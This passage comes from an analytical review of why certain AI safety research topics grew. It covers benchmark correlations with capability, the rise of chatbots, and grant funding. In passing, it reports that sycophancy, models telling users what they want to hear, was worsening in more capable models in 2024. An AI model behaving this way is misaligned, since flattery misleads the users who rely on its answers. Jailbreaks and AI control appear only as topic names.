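| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
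| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The table shows that the safety research accepted at these venues relies heavily on automated metrics, but not that metrics caused its growth. Ethics papers used them less often, yet there were almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years.

A comparison of safety with ethics also cannot explain differences within safety research. If almost every safety paper uses automated metrics, they do little to distinguish popular topics from niche ones. Some cases fit the explanation. Attacks on image classifiers had a simple score and spread widely, while agent foundations relies on theory and stayed small. Moral tests for language models are a counterexample. Many are cheap to run and easy to score, but there were only 69 papers on them by mid-2025.

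A topic's popularity could also lead to a good benchmark, by giving researchers a reason to build one. Comparing the topic's growth before and after its first standard benchmark would help separate these possibilities. Without that comparison, the measurement explanation is plausible but untested.

### Topics that overlap with general progress

The second possibility is that researchers adopt safety topics that also help them build better models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, provides the most relevant data. It examined whether scores on safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. The title refers to presenting such improvements as progress on safety.

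The main analysis had three steps:

1. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into one. This method finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. The result, the capabilities score, accounted for 71% of the variation.
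3. They calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on the capabilities score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. For image models, they used accuracy on ordinary photographs as the capabilities score.

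If overlap with general ability explained adoption, the topics with the highest correlations should have spread most. The last column of the table below gives a rough judgement of each topic's uptake, based on the publication evidence.

| Topic | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% | Wide |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY, GPQA | 89%, 78% | Limited |
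| Machine ethics: moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% | Small but growing |
| Machine ethics: conduct | MACHIAVELLI | −50% | Very small |
| Small pixel changes to images | A standard attack on ImageNet | −42% | Wide |
| Jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% | Wide |
| Bias | Three tests | −37% to 33% | Wide |
| Calibration | Root mean square error | 20% | Wide |

The pattern does not support overlap as a general explanation. Overlap fits the case of RLHF, because models that people prefer also tend to be more capable. But image attacks, jailbreaks, bias and calibration all spread widely despite low or negative correlations, and scalable oversight has high correlations but little uptake. Ren and colleagues remark that scalable oversight attracted effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but few people elsewhere, though they give no figures.

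This is only a rough test, because Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks and did not ask why researchers choose topics. A correlation between scores also does not show whether a method is useful. For example, more capable models correctly answer more of the difficult science questions in GPQA, but that does not show whether having two AI systems debate the answers helps a human judge them.

The analysis left out interpretability, anomaly detection and trojans because they lacked well-established benchmarks, so the overlap explanation is untested for the largest safety subfield at the main conferences. Correlations among chat models in 2024 are also poor evidence about what attracted researchers to adversarial examples in 2017.

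### How reliable are the correlations?

The result can depend on the metric, even for a single topic. Ren and colleagues compared accuracy with two measures of calibration and found a correlation of 20% for the root mean square error and 96% for the Brier score. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it tends to improve with general ability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in tests of AI agents. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether their actions were unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. Their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16 with those scores.

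Small samples can also mislead. That second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but fell to 0.16 among 20. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in seven models (a correlation of −0.64), which disappeared in a group of 18 (0.02). When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

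Ren and colleagues had a larger sample, but 26 models still leave a wide margin of error. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with true values from about 0% to 70%. Models from the same company share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is greater. The correlations near 80% are much less uncertain.

These correlations may also change as models improve. A summary post about the study, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, explains that truthfulness had seemed less correlated with scale in weaker models. It predicts the same change for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which was getting worse in more capable models in 2024.

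*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks assess the potential for harm, so a more capable model can score worse because it can do more harm. For example, GPT-5 might help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could not produce. The sign of the correlation between capability and safety scores therefore depends partly on whether a benchmark measures the ability to avoid mistakes or the ability to cause harm.

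### The arrival of chatbots

Safety's share of accepted papers jumped between 2023 and 2024. Given the usual delay before publication, this timing fits well with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the deployment of chat models.

Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for both the timing and some of the choice of topics. Chatbots gave researchers a system that anyone could attack from a web browser, and companies needed methods to make the chatbots' answers more helpful and less harmful. Red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards all deal with these problems.

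But at about the same time, governments founded safety institutes in 2023, public warnings about AI became more prominent, and language model research as a whole grew rapidly. A jump in one year isn't enough evidence to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of chatbots. Chatbots also can't explain the earlier boom in research on adversarial examples, or why scalable oversight remained much smaller than alignment training when both concern language models.

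A useful test would be to measure safety's share of language-model papers. If that share stayed constant while language-model research grew, chatbots increased the number of safety papers mainly by expanding language-model research as a whole. If the share rose, researchers were also becoming more interested in safety. Neither of the two 2026 conference counts includes this measurement, so the explanation is still based on timing.

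### Funding

The compiler of the 323-event timeline of AI safety also recorded 79 grants worth $763.6 million and compared them with preprint counts for each topic. The comparison used this formula:

gap = log₂(papers ÷ (*r* × grants))

Here *r* is the average number of papers per dollar across the field. If that average is 30 papers per million dollars, we would expect a topic with $2 million in grants to have 60 papers. If it has 240, that is four times the expected number, which gives a gap of 2.

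Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its $1.04 million in grants. Scalable oversight, agent foundations and governance had fewer than expected. The timeline contains no itemised grants for red-teaming or reward modelling, although researchers have published many papers on both.

If the figures were complete, they would count strongly against the idea that grants determine which topics spread, but they exclude the salaries that companies pay their own researchers, which probably matter a great deal for interpretability and RLHF. They also exclude investments. Adding just the $50 million that the interpretability company Goodfire raised from investors would increase interpretability's funding almost 50-fold and eliminate its 37-fold lead.

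The grant data have other weaknesses:

- **Uneven collection:** the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, so some of the apparent growth in events reflects the search.
- **Announced budgets:** some government entries are multi-year programme budgets that agencies had not yet spent.
- **Money without a topic:** $326.1 million, or 43% of the total, went to field-building, such as fellowships and regranting funds. The people it supports may write papers on any topic.

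Funding also takes time to lead to papers, and may never do so. From 2021 to 2023, Redwood Research received at least $32 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, but the main conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control from 2019 to 2026. Redwood received some of this money before it had a formal agenda for control, and much of the resulting work may have appeared outside these conferences.

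The overall timing does not settle the question either. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was long the field's main donor. Its yearly spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024, though its own estimate for 2024 is $50 million. The number of safety preprints rose sixfold over the same period. But governments had started to spend large sums by then, and students who received support in 2021 may not have published until years later.

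Papers' acknowledgements are a more direct measure. The tracker found credits to Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers, about 5% of those with available text. The next most credited philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appeared in 10 and 8. Judging by the acknowledgements, philanthropy did not directly fund most of these papers, but it may have paid for some authors' training or jobs earlier in their careers.

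Funding can also change how researchers describe their work. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers present general improvements to models as safety research in order to appeal to funders. They do not estimate how often this happens, but comparing grant applications with the resulting papers would be one way to find out.

Safety funders have also paid for some of the bibliometric evidence. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found CSET, whose staff produced the citation clusters and the ETO classifier. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, supported the tracker with a small grant. This funding is a good reason to compare the counts with results from researchers who have other funders and different views, such as Silva and Oduro, though it does not mean that the counts are biased.
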